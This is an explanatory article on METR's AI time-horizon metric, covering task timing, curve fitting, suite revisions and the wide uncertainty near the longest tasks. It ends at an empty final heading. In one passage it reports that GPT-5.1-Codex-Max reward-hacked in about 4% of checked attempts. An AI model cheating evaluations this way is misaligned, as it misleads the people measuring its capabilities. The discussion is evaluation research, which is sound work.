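# Time-horizon measurements near and above the longest tasks in an evaluation suite

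## What a time horizon measures, and how METR computes it

A time horizon measures what an AI system can do by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length is the time a task takes a skilled person. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. "Time horizon" without a percentage usually means the 50% figure. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and the dangers they may pose, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025).

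The time horizon drew attention because it had grown so steadily, doubling about every seven months since 2019. By 2026 METR had too few long tasks to measure the strongest models well, and in May of that year it marked all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. The problem comes from how METR computes the time horizon, particularly from steps that have little effect on the result for a model in the middle of the range.

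The hours in a time horizon measure how long tasks take people, not how long a model spends on them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new measurements, AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. They take fewer actions, look up less and often write a program in one go. METR does not publish their running times, which vary a great deal with the company serving the model and the exact set-up. A 2026 METR note on the method's limitations, written by one of the 2025 paper's main authors, describes the time horizon as an amount of serial human labor, meaning work that can't be split among people working at the same time. A thousand one-hour math problems therefore count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could share them out. METR's typical long task is more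 like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what came before.

### Why human time

Most measurements of AI come from benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks on which a model's score is the share it gets right. David Rein, a co-author of the paper, described the usual life cycle of a benchmark in a podcast interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. Models do badly at first, developers improve them, and scores climb until the benchmark saturates, at 100% or somewhat lower if the answer key contains errors. Researchers then move to a harder benchmark, whose scores are not on the same scale as the old ones. Anyone comparing the models of 2017 with those of 2025 had to judge informally how much harder the newer questions were. The time a task takes a human offers a common scale, because it can be measured for both a three-second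 task and an eight-hour one.

Daniel Filan, who conducted the interview, suggested measuring difficulty instead by asking people to rate each task or by recording how many of them succeed at it. Rein replied that such ratings mostly track expertise, which existing benchmarks already cover well. Models could already solve olympiad mathematics that very few people can do, yet they struggled with multi-step errands. METR wanted to exclude expertise and get closer to measuring the number of actions a task requires. Filan objected that this hides real differences between tasks. Multiplying two two-digit numbers and solving an easy differential equation might each take a couple of minutes for someone who knows how, but the equation takes far more learning. Rein agreed, and said that reading human time as a measure of "agency" was still speculative.

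The better argument for using human time is that it predicts success. In the 2025 study, Kwa and colleagues found that models succeeded less often on longer tasks, with a correlation of −0.91 between the logarithm of human time and the models' average success rate. By comparison, the results of one model correlated with those of another at only 0.73 on average. But when the researchers scored the longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as a changing environment or a resource that runs out, they found that models did worse on messy tasks than length alone would predict.

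### The tasks and the people who timed them

The March 2025 task suite, TH1, contained 170 tasks from three sources. METR wrote 66 of them, the Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), for the study. Each is a single step that takes a person between one and thirty seconds. Another 97 came from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), which covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, with tasks that run from a minute to around 30 hours. The last seven came from RE-Bench, a set of open-ended research problems in machine learning, each eight hours long.

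| Human time | Source | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | SWAA | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | HCAST | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | HCAST | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | HCAST | Write a script that converts data between two formats, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | HCAST | Speed up a program for testing trading strategies, aiming for a factor of 30, by writing custom graphics-chip code |
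| 8 hours | RE-Bench | Repair a language model whose word representations are in scrambled order |

Nearly all the tasks are computer work. Rein said on AXRP that this is mainly because METR worries most about AI that speeds up AI research, and because a program can check the answers. METR expects time horizons in other kinds of work to differ widely from those measured on these tasks.

To find the length of an HCAST task, METR paid professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt it in the same computing environment as the AI systems. METR recorded their screens to prevent cheating and paid bonuses for success and speed. Of roughly 460 such attempts, called human baselines, 286 succeeded. For 21 HCAST tasks without a usable baseline, METR's researchers estimated the length from informal trial runs and from similar tasks. METR's staff timed the SWAA tasks in a custom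 web application, because the normal set-up adds seconds of overhead to a task that may last only two seconds. RE-Bench tasks have no set point of completion. People had eight hours to get the best score they could, so METR set the length at eight hours and counted an AI attempt as a success if it matched the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

When several people succeeded at a task, METR took the geometric mean of their times, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* times. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. The geometric mean suits human completion times because they tend to differ by ratios, and it keeps one very slow person from dominating the result.

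Failed attempts did not count towards task length. Kwa and colleagues judged that many people had failed for reasons that do not apply to models, such as boredom or the wrong background, and the payment scheme had rewarded giving up early and moving on. They calculated a time horizon of about an hour and a half for the baseliners themselves, although METR was paying for up to eight hours of work, and they considered that figure artificially low. But leaving out the failures makes hard tasks look shorter, because their length is based only on the people who succeeded. This bias should be largest for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded.

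The people METR timed were also new to each problem. When METR gave contractors some pending repairs to its own software, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. METR therefore advises thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours.

### From successes and failures to a number of minutes

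Each AI model works inside a scaffold, a program that lets it run commands and see the results. In the 2025 study each model made about eight attempts at each task, and METR scored every attempt as a success or a failure. It then fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% success on short tasks towards zero on long ones:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the task length, and the function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For each model, the fitting procedure finds the h and β that best match its record of successes and failures. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β, determines how fast the probability of success falls as tasks get longer.

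The formula is easier to read in odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β

With a slope of 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds. Solving for t gives the task length at which the model should succeed with any chosen probability p:

t = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For an 80% success rate, 1/p − 1 is 0.25, so the 80% time horizon is h × 0.25^(1/β). If a model has a 50% time horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 1, its 80% time horizon is 15 minutes. With a slope of 0.5 it would be less than 4 minutes, and with a slope of 2 it would be 30 minutes. Two models with the same 50% time horizon can therefore differ greatly in how reliable they are on shorter tasks.

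The best model in the original study, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% time horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% time horizon of about 15 minutes, which implies a slope close to 1. METR has since revised both numbers. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on human judgment in autonomous AI, quotes METR's March 2026 figures for the same model and suite as about 55 and 20 minutes. The 50% figure changed little, but the 80% figure rose by a third, which raises the implied slope to about 1.4.

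A model with a 50% success rate at a given task length may succeed every time on some tasks of that length and fail every time on others. METR gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of the uncertainty in a time horizon therefore comes from which tasks happen to be in the suite, and repeating the same tasks does little to reduce it.

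Many tasks come in families, such as a set of crossword puzzles of different sizes, and a model that can do one task in a family can often do the others. METR therefore gives each task in a family of n tasks a weight of 1/√n, so nine related tasks together count as much as three unrelated ones.

The other allowance is the confidence interval. METR draws a random set of families from the suite, with repeats allowed, then draws tasks within each of those families and attempts within each of those tasks. It fits the curve again to the resampled data to get a new time horizon. It repeats this 10,000 times, and the range containing the middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval. Drawing whole families first accounts for the fact that a model tends to succeed or fail on related tasks together. Treating those tasks as independent would make the interval too narrow.

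### The trend through successive models

To measure progress, METR plots the logarithm of each model's time horizon against its release date and fits a straight line by ordinary least squares. A straight line on this plot means exponential growth, and the doubling time is log 2 divided by the line's slope. METR uses only models that were among the best of their day, starting with OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019.

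Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% time horizon doubled every 212 days across the eleven models in the original trend, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. The 80% time horizon grew at almost the same rate, doubling every 213 days, but in early 2025 it was only 15 minutes, compared with 59 minutes for the 50% horizon. Toby Ord pointed out in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that this gap is about two doublings, so on this trend a task that models could do half the time in early 2025 would be one they could do 80% of the time about 14 months later.

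The researchers trusted the trend more than any single point on it. If a suite contains tasks that are easy for AI, every model's time horizon will be too long by a similar factor, which raises the trend line but barely changes its slope. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the public announcement of the study, estimates that if all the measurements were wrong by a factor of ten, the predicted date of a given capability would shift by only around two years. This is because a factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings, and each doubling takes about seven months.

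The pace was less certain. Models from 2024 and early 2025 lay above the long-run trend line, and in September 2025 Rein told AXRP that a four-month doubling time had been the better guide since 2024. He had very low confidence in this, however, and called it "pretty sketchy" to fit separate lines to so few points. The paper projected that the time horizon would reach one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031 if the long-run trend held and carried over to real software work.

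The headline time horizons from 2025 were soon out of date. The version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) already reported a time horizon of around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3.

### Why a scale in hours can hide its own ceiling

Suppose every pupil in a class gets full marks on an arithmetic exam. The teacher learns that they can all do the arithmetic on the exam, but not who is strongest or whether any of them is ready for calculus. To rank them, the teacher would need questions that some pupils get right and others get wrong.

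Kwa and colleagues explained in the original time-horizon paper that showing a model has a 50% time horizon of about t minutes requires many tasks of about that length on which the model succeeds about half the time. They warned that such a collection might be impractical to build for very long time horizons, because each baseline takes so much expert time and a person often has to grade hard, realistic work.

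METR had already met this problem at the other end of the scale. The shortest HCAST tasks took about a minute, and GPT-3 failed all of them, so METR could not use the suite to distinguish GPT-3 from a weaker model. METR wrote the shorter SWAA tasks to fix this. Timing people on them was quick because an attempt can take only two seconds, whereas a single attempt at a task at the top of the scale can take an expert several days.

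Saturation is easy to notice in test scores because they stop at 100%, but a time horizon has no maximum. The fitted logistic curve extends past the longest task in the suite, and as long as it slopes downward, it crosses 50% somewhere, even if the suite has no tasks of that length.

A made-up example shows how much one result can change a time horizon that lies beyond the longest tasks in a suite. Suppose a suite has twenty one-hour tasks and twenty eight-hour tasks, and a model attempts each task once. A middling model passes 15 of the short tasks and 5 of the long ones. Its fitted time horizon is 2.8 hours, and one more success on a long task would raise it to 3.2. A much stronger model passes 18 of the short tasks and 15 of the long ones, so its odds of success are 9 to 1 at one hour and 3 to 1 at eight. Making the tasks eight times as long cuts the odds to a third, so the fitted curve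 reaches even odds after another factor of eight, at 64 hours, which is eight times the length of the longest task in the suite. If the stronger model had passed one more long task, its time horizon would have been about 280 hours, and with one fewer it would have been about 30.

Resampling would show some of this uncertainty as a very wide confidence interval. But it can only redraw tasks already in the suite, so it would not reveal a sharp drop in the model's success somewhere beyond eight hours.

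## 2025 to January 2026: models approach the longest tasks and METR adds more

When METR published TH1 in March 2025, the best model had a time horizon of about an hour, while the longest tasks in the suite took people around 30 hours. METR's estimates for three models from the second half of 2025 show how quickly that gap narrowed.

| Model | Estimate published | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | 80% time horizon |
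|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | about 1 h to 4 h 30 min | 26 min |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2 h 42 min | 1 h 15 min to 5 h 50 min | 30 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 27 min |

GPT-5's interval ended at four and a half hours, as quoted in a thread that tdko started on the forum LessWrong. METR still had a fair number of longer tasks, so the suite covered every plausible value.

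By November METR had to check whether this was still true. Its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, was a risk assessment meant to establish what OpenAI's models could not do, then and over the following six months. METR projected a worst-case time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026 and expected most extrapolations to stay below 20 hours. Both figures were below what METR thought a model would need to speed up AI research tenfold or to survive on its own outside human control. The argument would fail if the suite had too few hard tasks to reveal a long time horizon.

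METR's staff therefore read through failed attempts and found seven tasks that were broken or ambiguous. Removing those tasks raised the model's time horizon by 28%, to 3 hours 28 minutes. GPT-5's rose by the same percentage, so the comparison between the two models did not change. METR warned that the exercise was biased, because reviewing failures can only reveal reasons to raise a score.

METR also calculated a time horizon for an imaginary "composite" agent, which gets the best result that any real agent achieved on each task. The result was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the seven faulty tasks. No real agent could match this, since METR picked the luckiest agent for each task after seeing the results, but the calculation showed that TH1 could produce a figure that high. METR concluded that the suite was not saturated, while acknowledging that it contained relatively few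 tasks that models still failed.

A few attempts could already change the estimate a lot. METR found reward hacking, where the model cheats to get a passing score, in 14 attempts, about 4% of those it checked. Counting them as failures cut the time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes, and the upper limit from 10 hours to 6. METR also tried the model on two projects outside the suite that it expected to take a programmer more than 20 hours: a program that tells people when and where to stargaze, and a text adventure game built to a specification. The model failed all five attempts at each, as GPT-5 had.

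Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was the first model whose confidence interval had an upper limit longer than almost every task in the suite. The limit, 20 hours 25 minutes, exceeded even the composite agent's time horizon. METR did not believe that the model could do 20-hour tasks and, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, attributed the high limit to noise from limited test data. Confidence intervals had usually run from about half the estimate to about twice it, but this one reached more than four times the estimate. METR's January 2026 note on the method's limitations said its author had "no idea" whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

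The 50% time horizon doubled between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, but the 80% time horizon barely changed. By the formula given earlier, the implied slope β fell from about 0.83 to 0.58, so Opus 4.5's success rate declined more gently as tasks got longer. A flatter curve also makes the time horizon more sensitive to changes in success rates. Doubling the time horizon requires multiplying the odds of success at every task length by 2^β, which is 1.8 at GPT-5's slope and 1.5 at Opus 4.5's. METR cautions against reading the 80% figure as a separate measurement. The curve has only two parameters, so better results on long tasks can flatten it and lower the 80% time horizon even if the model does no worse on short ones.

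### The tasks behind the 2025 figures

It is hard to tell from TH1's total of 170 tasks how many could help measure these models' time horizons. The table combines the original paper's breakdown of the suite with two later counts. The number of tasks of eight hours or more comes from *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR's January 2026 announcement of the next suite. The counts of tasks between one and four hours come from *How to game the METR plot*, a critique posted online in December 2025.

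| Human time | Tasks in TH1 |
|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 66 |
| 1 to 2 hours | 8 |
| 2 to 4 hours | 6 |
| 8 hours or more | 14 |
| All other lengths (1 minute to 1 hour, and 4 to 8 hours) | 76 |

A model like GPT-5 should pass nearly all of the 66 shortest tasks, so they provide almost no information about it. Half of the 14 longest tasks are the eight-hour RE-Bench problems.

The critic admired the time horizon as a measure but thought people were inferring far too much from it. The critic pointed out that the best models' time horizons rose from about one hour to more than four during 2025, and that METR had only 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range to measure that progress.

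The main example was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded on about 60% of tasks of one to two hours, more than its 50% time horizon of 59 minutes would predict. The time horizon was so low because the model failed all six tasks of two to four hours, which lowered the whole curve. Most of the six were capture-the-flag contests, in which a player breaks into a computer system to find a hidden piece of text. The author suspected that Anthropic had avoided training the model in hacking because of the danger of misuse. If so, the failures would have little to do with the tasks' length.

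Six tasks are too few to show whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet does worse than its fitted curve. The curve gives it about a one-in-four chance on a task of just under three hours, so a model that followed the curve exactly would still fail all six tasks of that length about one time in six, if the tasks were unrelated.

The critique's title refers to another weakness. The paper that introduced HCAST describes each task's topic, so a developer could buy or generate practice problems on the same topics, mainly cybersecurity and machine-learning engineering. With so few tasks, one or two extra successes would noticeably lengthen the time horizon. The author did not accuse any company of doing this on purpose, but developers have commercial reasons to train on these topics, and OpenAI had openly targeted them in its Codex models.

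Such training would distort the trend as well as the measurements of single models. It would raise only the newer models' results, making the trend steeper, whereas a suite that is too easy would raise every model's results.

### How far the replies answer the critique

The author also argued that METR's formula produced exponential growth almost automatically. The author recovered much the same trend using only each model's overall score, the task lengths and one fixed slope for every model.

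This was the weakest part of the critique. In the discussion below the post, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity replaced the logistic curve with a cruder one and still found exponential growth. Another reader used no overall curve, but estimated the success rate at each task length from tasks of similar length and kept every length at which a 50% success rate could not be ruled out. The intervals were wider, because this method cannot use results from much shorter or longer tasks, but the overall trend was similar. The critic eventually accepted that the choice of curve did not matter.

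The METR employee offered a simpler explanation for the trend. The tasks are spread roughly evenly over the logarithm of length, and models' scores have risen by about the same amount each year, so each year's gain multiplies the time horizon by about the same factor. The formula does not make scores rise steadily, and if models had stopped improving for a year, the time horizon would have stopped growing too.

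However, the conversion magnifies small differences in score. One commenter compared overall scores of 66% for o3, 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 scored only nine percentage points higher than o3, but METR's time horizon for Opus 4.5 is about three times as long.

Several readers also discussed whether task length still predicts success when tasks shorter than a minute are left out. One recalculated the relationship without SWAA. Each doubling of length cut the average success rate by 7.6 percentage points, close to the 7.2 in the full suite. But length now explained only about half of the variation in success between tasks, down from 83%. A member of the team that built SWAA replied that narrowing the range of lengths always has this effect. In a suite of only 47-minute tasks, length would explain none of the variation, even if it mattered a lot in general. This is a fair defense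 of the method, but it leaves a practical difficulty for 2025, when the models of interest all fell within a narrow range.

The broadest reply was that the evidence for exponential growth comes from six years of models and from other sets of tasks, not from 14 tasks. Kwa and colleagues had repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real repairs to public software, using time estimates that the benchmark's creators had collected. They again found exponential growth, but the doubling time was around 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks.

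The researchers traced part of this gap to the time estimates. They had people attempt four repairs that were supposed to take less than 15 minutes, and the attempts took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. If the easy repairs take longer than estimated, the time horizons of weaker models should be longer than the ones measured, and growth since then has been slower than it looks. Claude 3 Opus had a time horizon of 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks and 0.8 minutes on SWE-bench Verified. The stronger o1 had time horizons of 39 and 51 minutes, respectively.

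METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to more benchmarks. METR left a benchmark out of the main analysis if, for more than half of the models, doubling task length multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28, because length was then too weak a predictor of success. Time horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but they were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require operating a computer by sight.

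These replications make it hard to dismiss exponential growth as a product of 14 tasks or of one formula, but they do not show how fast it was in 2025. As another commenter objected, a six-year trend may be a poor guide to the most recent pace when the industry has changed so much, and SWE-bench Verified gave a doubling time half as long as METR's own. The critique was right that TH1 could not rank closely matched models or measure a change of pace over a few months. One of the original paper's authors agreed in the discussion that the limited number and range of tasks was one of the main reasons for caution. In METR's January note, written soon afterwards, the same author advised readers not to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

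METR was already preparing more tasks, which would reduce the influence of any one result. Adding tasks on the same topics would not rule out that a company had trained its models to do well on METR's suite, though nobody in the exchange showed that one had.

### What METR changed in TH1.1

According to METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025), most of the tasks used to measure the original time horizons took people eight hours or less, and the best models could already complete many of them. METR was therefore building longer tasks and improving its existing ones. On January 29, 2026, it released TH1.1, which enlarged the suite mainly with tasks METR already had.

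METR removed 15 of the 170 tasks in TH1 and added 73, bringing the total to 228. All the new tasks came from HCAST. METR had not included them in the original study, but they had since passed its quality checks. It also revised 53 tasks, changing the definition of 27, the human time of 13, and both for the other 13. Most of the tasks it removed or revised had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or easy opportunities to cheat.

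The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 in TH1 to 31 in the new suite. METR had measured human times for six of the 14 but only five of the 31, and it relied on estimates for the other 26. Confidence intervals do not reflect the uncertainty in these estimates, because resampling treats the length of each task as fixed. The added tasks also did not extend the suite's maximum length. METR (2026) noted in March that none of the tasks was over 30 hours long.

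At the same time, METR moved its evaluations from Vivaria, a platform it developed in 2023, to Inspect, a widely used open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. To see how much the software mattered, METR compared five models on the old tasks using both platforms. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on Vivaria, probably because its scaffold suited them. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 122 minutes on Vivaria and 164 minutes on Inspect, but METR found no significant difference in its underlying scores. On the new tasks, three models had nearly identical time horizons on both platforms.

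METR attributed most of the changes in time horizons to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. o3's time horizon fell from 94 to 78 minutes when METR ran the old tasks on the Inspect software, then rose to 121 minutes on the new suite. The net increase of 29% therefore understates the effect of the new tasks.

METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models that had TH1 figures. Of the rest, some were no longer publicly available, others needed a different scaffold, and many had been too far behind the best models of their day to affect the trend. The table shows METR's old and new figures, in minutes, for seven of the 14.

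| Model | TH1 (95% interval) | TH1.1 (95% interval) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
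| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

All the new estimates in the table lie inside the old intervals, except the one for the November 2023 version of GPT-4. The estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the critique's main example, changed by only 7%. This is some evidence that the model's failures on six tasks did not badly distort the original estimate, although the two suites have too much in common for a strict test.

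The estimate for Opus 4.5 gained the most precision. The upper limit of its interval fell from about 21 hours to about 12, or from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. METR described the intervals for recent models in general as "significantly tighter", but this does not fit GPT-5, whose upper limit was about four times its lower limit on both suites. The extra long tasks helped most at the long end of the range, where TH1 had been weakest.

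### Why new tasks changed the trend

METR had not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on TH1.1, so to draw a trend back to 2019 it joined their old estimates to the new estimates for later models. This is reasonable only if a one-hour time horizon means roughly the same on both suites. Adding 73 more HCAST tasks would probably have changed the three early models' estimates little, since those estimates come from the SWAA tasks.

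The joined trend has a doubling time of 196 days, the same as the trend from TH1 alone. (The original figure of 212 days had come down as METR added newer models.) When METR looked only at models released since 2023, the two suites gave different doubling times.

| Models included | Doubling time on TH1 | Doubling time with TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (joined estimates) |
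| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The agreement over the whole period offers limited reassurance because both lines start from the same three early estimates, and points far from the average date have the most influence on a fitted line's slope. The data after 2023 excludes those three estimates, so the changes in the others become visible.

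OpenAI released the first version of GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, 986 days later. On TH1, their time horizons were 5.4 and 289 minutes, a difference of 5.7 doublings, or one doubling every 172 days. On TH1.1, the same two models had time horizons of 3.5 and 320 minutes, a difference of 6.5 doublings, or one every 151 days. If the new suite had lengthened both time horizons by the same factor, the doubling time would have stayed at 172 days.

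New tasks can change the time horizons of weak and strong models by different amounts, because human time is only a rough guide to how hard a task is for AI. Suppose METR adds a set of eight-hour tasks that are unusually easy for AI. GPT-4 fails them, as it failed the old ones, but Opus 4.5 passes many of them and its time horizon grows. If METR also replaces some easy ten-minute tasks with harder ones, GPT-4's time horizon shrinks, while Opus 4.5 still passes nearly all of them. Both changes widen the gap between the two models' time horizons, which makes progress look faster.

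METR thought it likely that something like this had happened and that the new tasks came from a slightly different range of difficulty. It had no strict rule for choosing tasks, so any update could shift what the suite measured. METR considered TH1.1 the better suite and accepted the change, but said it had learned how important it was to define the kinds of tasks it wanted to measure.

The new doubling time since 2023, 131 days, lies just inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days. METR pointed out that this is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because the interval shows how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks. TH1.1 took 155 of its tasks from TH1, many of them unchanged, so the two results should have been closer. The choice of models may account for part of the difference, since METR fitted the TH1 trend to 17 leading models and the TH1.1 trend to 11.

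Errors in the estimated lengths of long tasks could bias the trend in the same way. Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, had raised this concern about TH1. If METR consistently overestimated how long these tasks take people, the newest models' time horizons would be too long, while older models, which fail long tasks, would be affected much less. If the error had doubled Opus 4.5's time horizon on TH1.1 and left GPT-4's unchanged, correcting it would lengthen the doubling time between the two models from 151 to 179 days, which would more than cancel the speed-up that came with the new suite. Over the whole period since GPT-2, the same error would matter about half as much, because it would be one doubling out of roughly 13 instead of 6.5.

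METR wrote in its announcement that even with 31 long tasks, the suite had relatively few that the latest models could not complete. METR prioritized raising the maximum time horizon it could measure, but Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, long before a suite of much longer tasks was ready.

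## February 2026: why the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was so uncertain

On February 20, 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 14.5 hours. On March 3 it lowered the estimate to about 12 hours after correcting an error in its curve fitting. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress and had recently joined METR, declined to take the 12-hour estimate literally. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra pointed out that the suite had few very long tasks and that METR had often estimated how long they take people without timing anyone.

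METR released TH1.1 at the end of January, and its *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February described TH1.1 as "now nearly saturated". Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, quoted David Rein of METR as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Joel Becker, also of METR, told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the original estimate from 14.5 hours to eight or 20.

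The estimate mattered because it was about twice that of the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier. Lee concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was better than its predecessors, but that nobody could say how much better, or whether progress had sped up.

### Tasks on both sides of the 50% point

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs shorter tasks that the model mostly completes and longer tasks that it mostly fails. Successes on one-hour tasks show only that the time horizon is probably longer than an hour. Failures on longer tasks keep the estimate from rising further. The longest tasks in the TH1.1 suite were 30 times as long as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon of about an hour, but only two and a half times as long as the estimate for Opus 4.6.

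How far a model's success rate should fall over that distance depends on the slope. METR's figures from March imply that the 80% time horizon of Opus 4.6 was about 1 hour 10 minutes, roughly a tenth of its 50% time horizon. Solving the formula for the 80% time horizon for the slope gives

β = log 0.25 / log(70/720) ≈ 0.6

The table compares this curve with a steeper one that also crosses 50% at 12 hours. The steeper curve has a slope of 1.4, the value implied by METR's revised figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

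| Task length | Predicted success, slope 0.6 | Predicted success, slope 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 82% | 97% |
| 8 hours | 56% | 64% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 46% | 40% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 22% |
| 66 hours (no such tasks in TH1.1) | 26% | 8% |

The curve for Opus 4.6 falls by only 19 percentage points between eight and 30 hours, the range that contains all of METR's long tasks, compared with 42 for the steeper curve. Because the slope is so gentle, a small error in the curve's height causes a large error in METR's estimate of where it crosses 50%.

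The number of long tasks determines how large that error is likely to be. TH1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more. If a model has an even chance on each, and the tasks are unrelated, the standard error of its success rate (the typical size of the error due to chance) is √(0.5 × 0.5/31), or about 9 percentage points. If good luck raises a model's success rate on 12-hour tasks from 50% to 59%, its odds of success rise from 1 to 1.44. With a slope of 0.6, this multiplies the estimated time horizon by 1.44^(1/0.6), or about 1.8. Bad luck of the same size divides it by 1.8, so a model with a true time horizon of 12 hours could easily get an estimate of 7 or 22 hours. With a slope of 1.4, the same 9-point error would change the estimate by a factor of only 1.3.

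METR runs each model six times on every task, which makes 186 attempts on the long tasks. If these attempts were independent, the standard error would be less than 4 points, but repeated attempts at the same task are not independent. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed METR's results for 26 models. All of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Opus 4.6 had mixed results on about half of the longest software tasks, so its repeated runs were more informative than usual, and a standard error of 9 points may be slightly too high.

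Related tasks increase the uncertainty, and the 228 tasks belong to only 79 families. If the 31 long tasks provided only as much information as 15 unrelated ones, the standard error would be 13 points instead of 9, and the typical error in the time horizon would be a factor of 2.4.

### Why the upper limit is further from the estimate

With a fixed slope, good and bad luck change the time horizon by similar factors. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 is much less symmetric, running from the estimate divided by 2.3 to the estimate multiplied by 5.5.

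The difference arises because METR estimates the slope from the same results. A simplified fit shows the effect by keeping the model's success rate on one-hour tasks fixed at 82% and varying its success rate on 16-hour tasks in steps of one standard error, or 9 percentage points. A logistic curve through each pair of success rates gives the following time horizons.

| Success on 16-hour tasks | Slope | 50% time horizon |
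|---|---|---|
| 28% | 0.89 | 5.5 hours |
| 37% | 0.74 | 7.8 hours |
| 46% | 0.60 | 12 hours |
| 55% | 0.47 | 24 hours |
| 64% | 0.34 | 87 hours |

More successes on long tasks raise the far end of the curve and make the curve flatter, both of which move the 50% point to the right. More failures lower the far end and make the curve steeper, so each one moves the 50% point back by less. Two standard errors either way give a range of 5.5 to 87 hours, close to METR's 5.3 to 66. The match is partly luck, since METR fits the curve to all 228 tasks, but both ranges are lopsided for the same reason.

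METR could directly check whether the true time horizon was five hours, because it would then expect Opus 4.6 to fail most of the tasks between eight and 30 hours. To confirm a time horizon of 66 hours, METR would have needed to observe failures mostly on tasks it did not have. In its March analysis, METR described this end of the curve as "not meaningfully constrained".

Ordinary test scores, by contrast, become more precise as they approach 100%. On a test with 31 questions, the standard error is 9 points for a score of 50% but only 4 points for a score of 95%. Those 4 points, however, correspond to a much larger change in the time horizon. With the slope still at 0.6, a fall from 95% to 91% on tasks of a given length would divide the time horizon by nearly three, and a rise to 99% would multiply it by almost 16. Cotra considers this growing uncertainty an advantage of the method, because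 testers should be less certain about a model's abilities when they run out of tasks that it cannot do.

### Comparing two strong models

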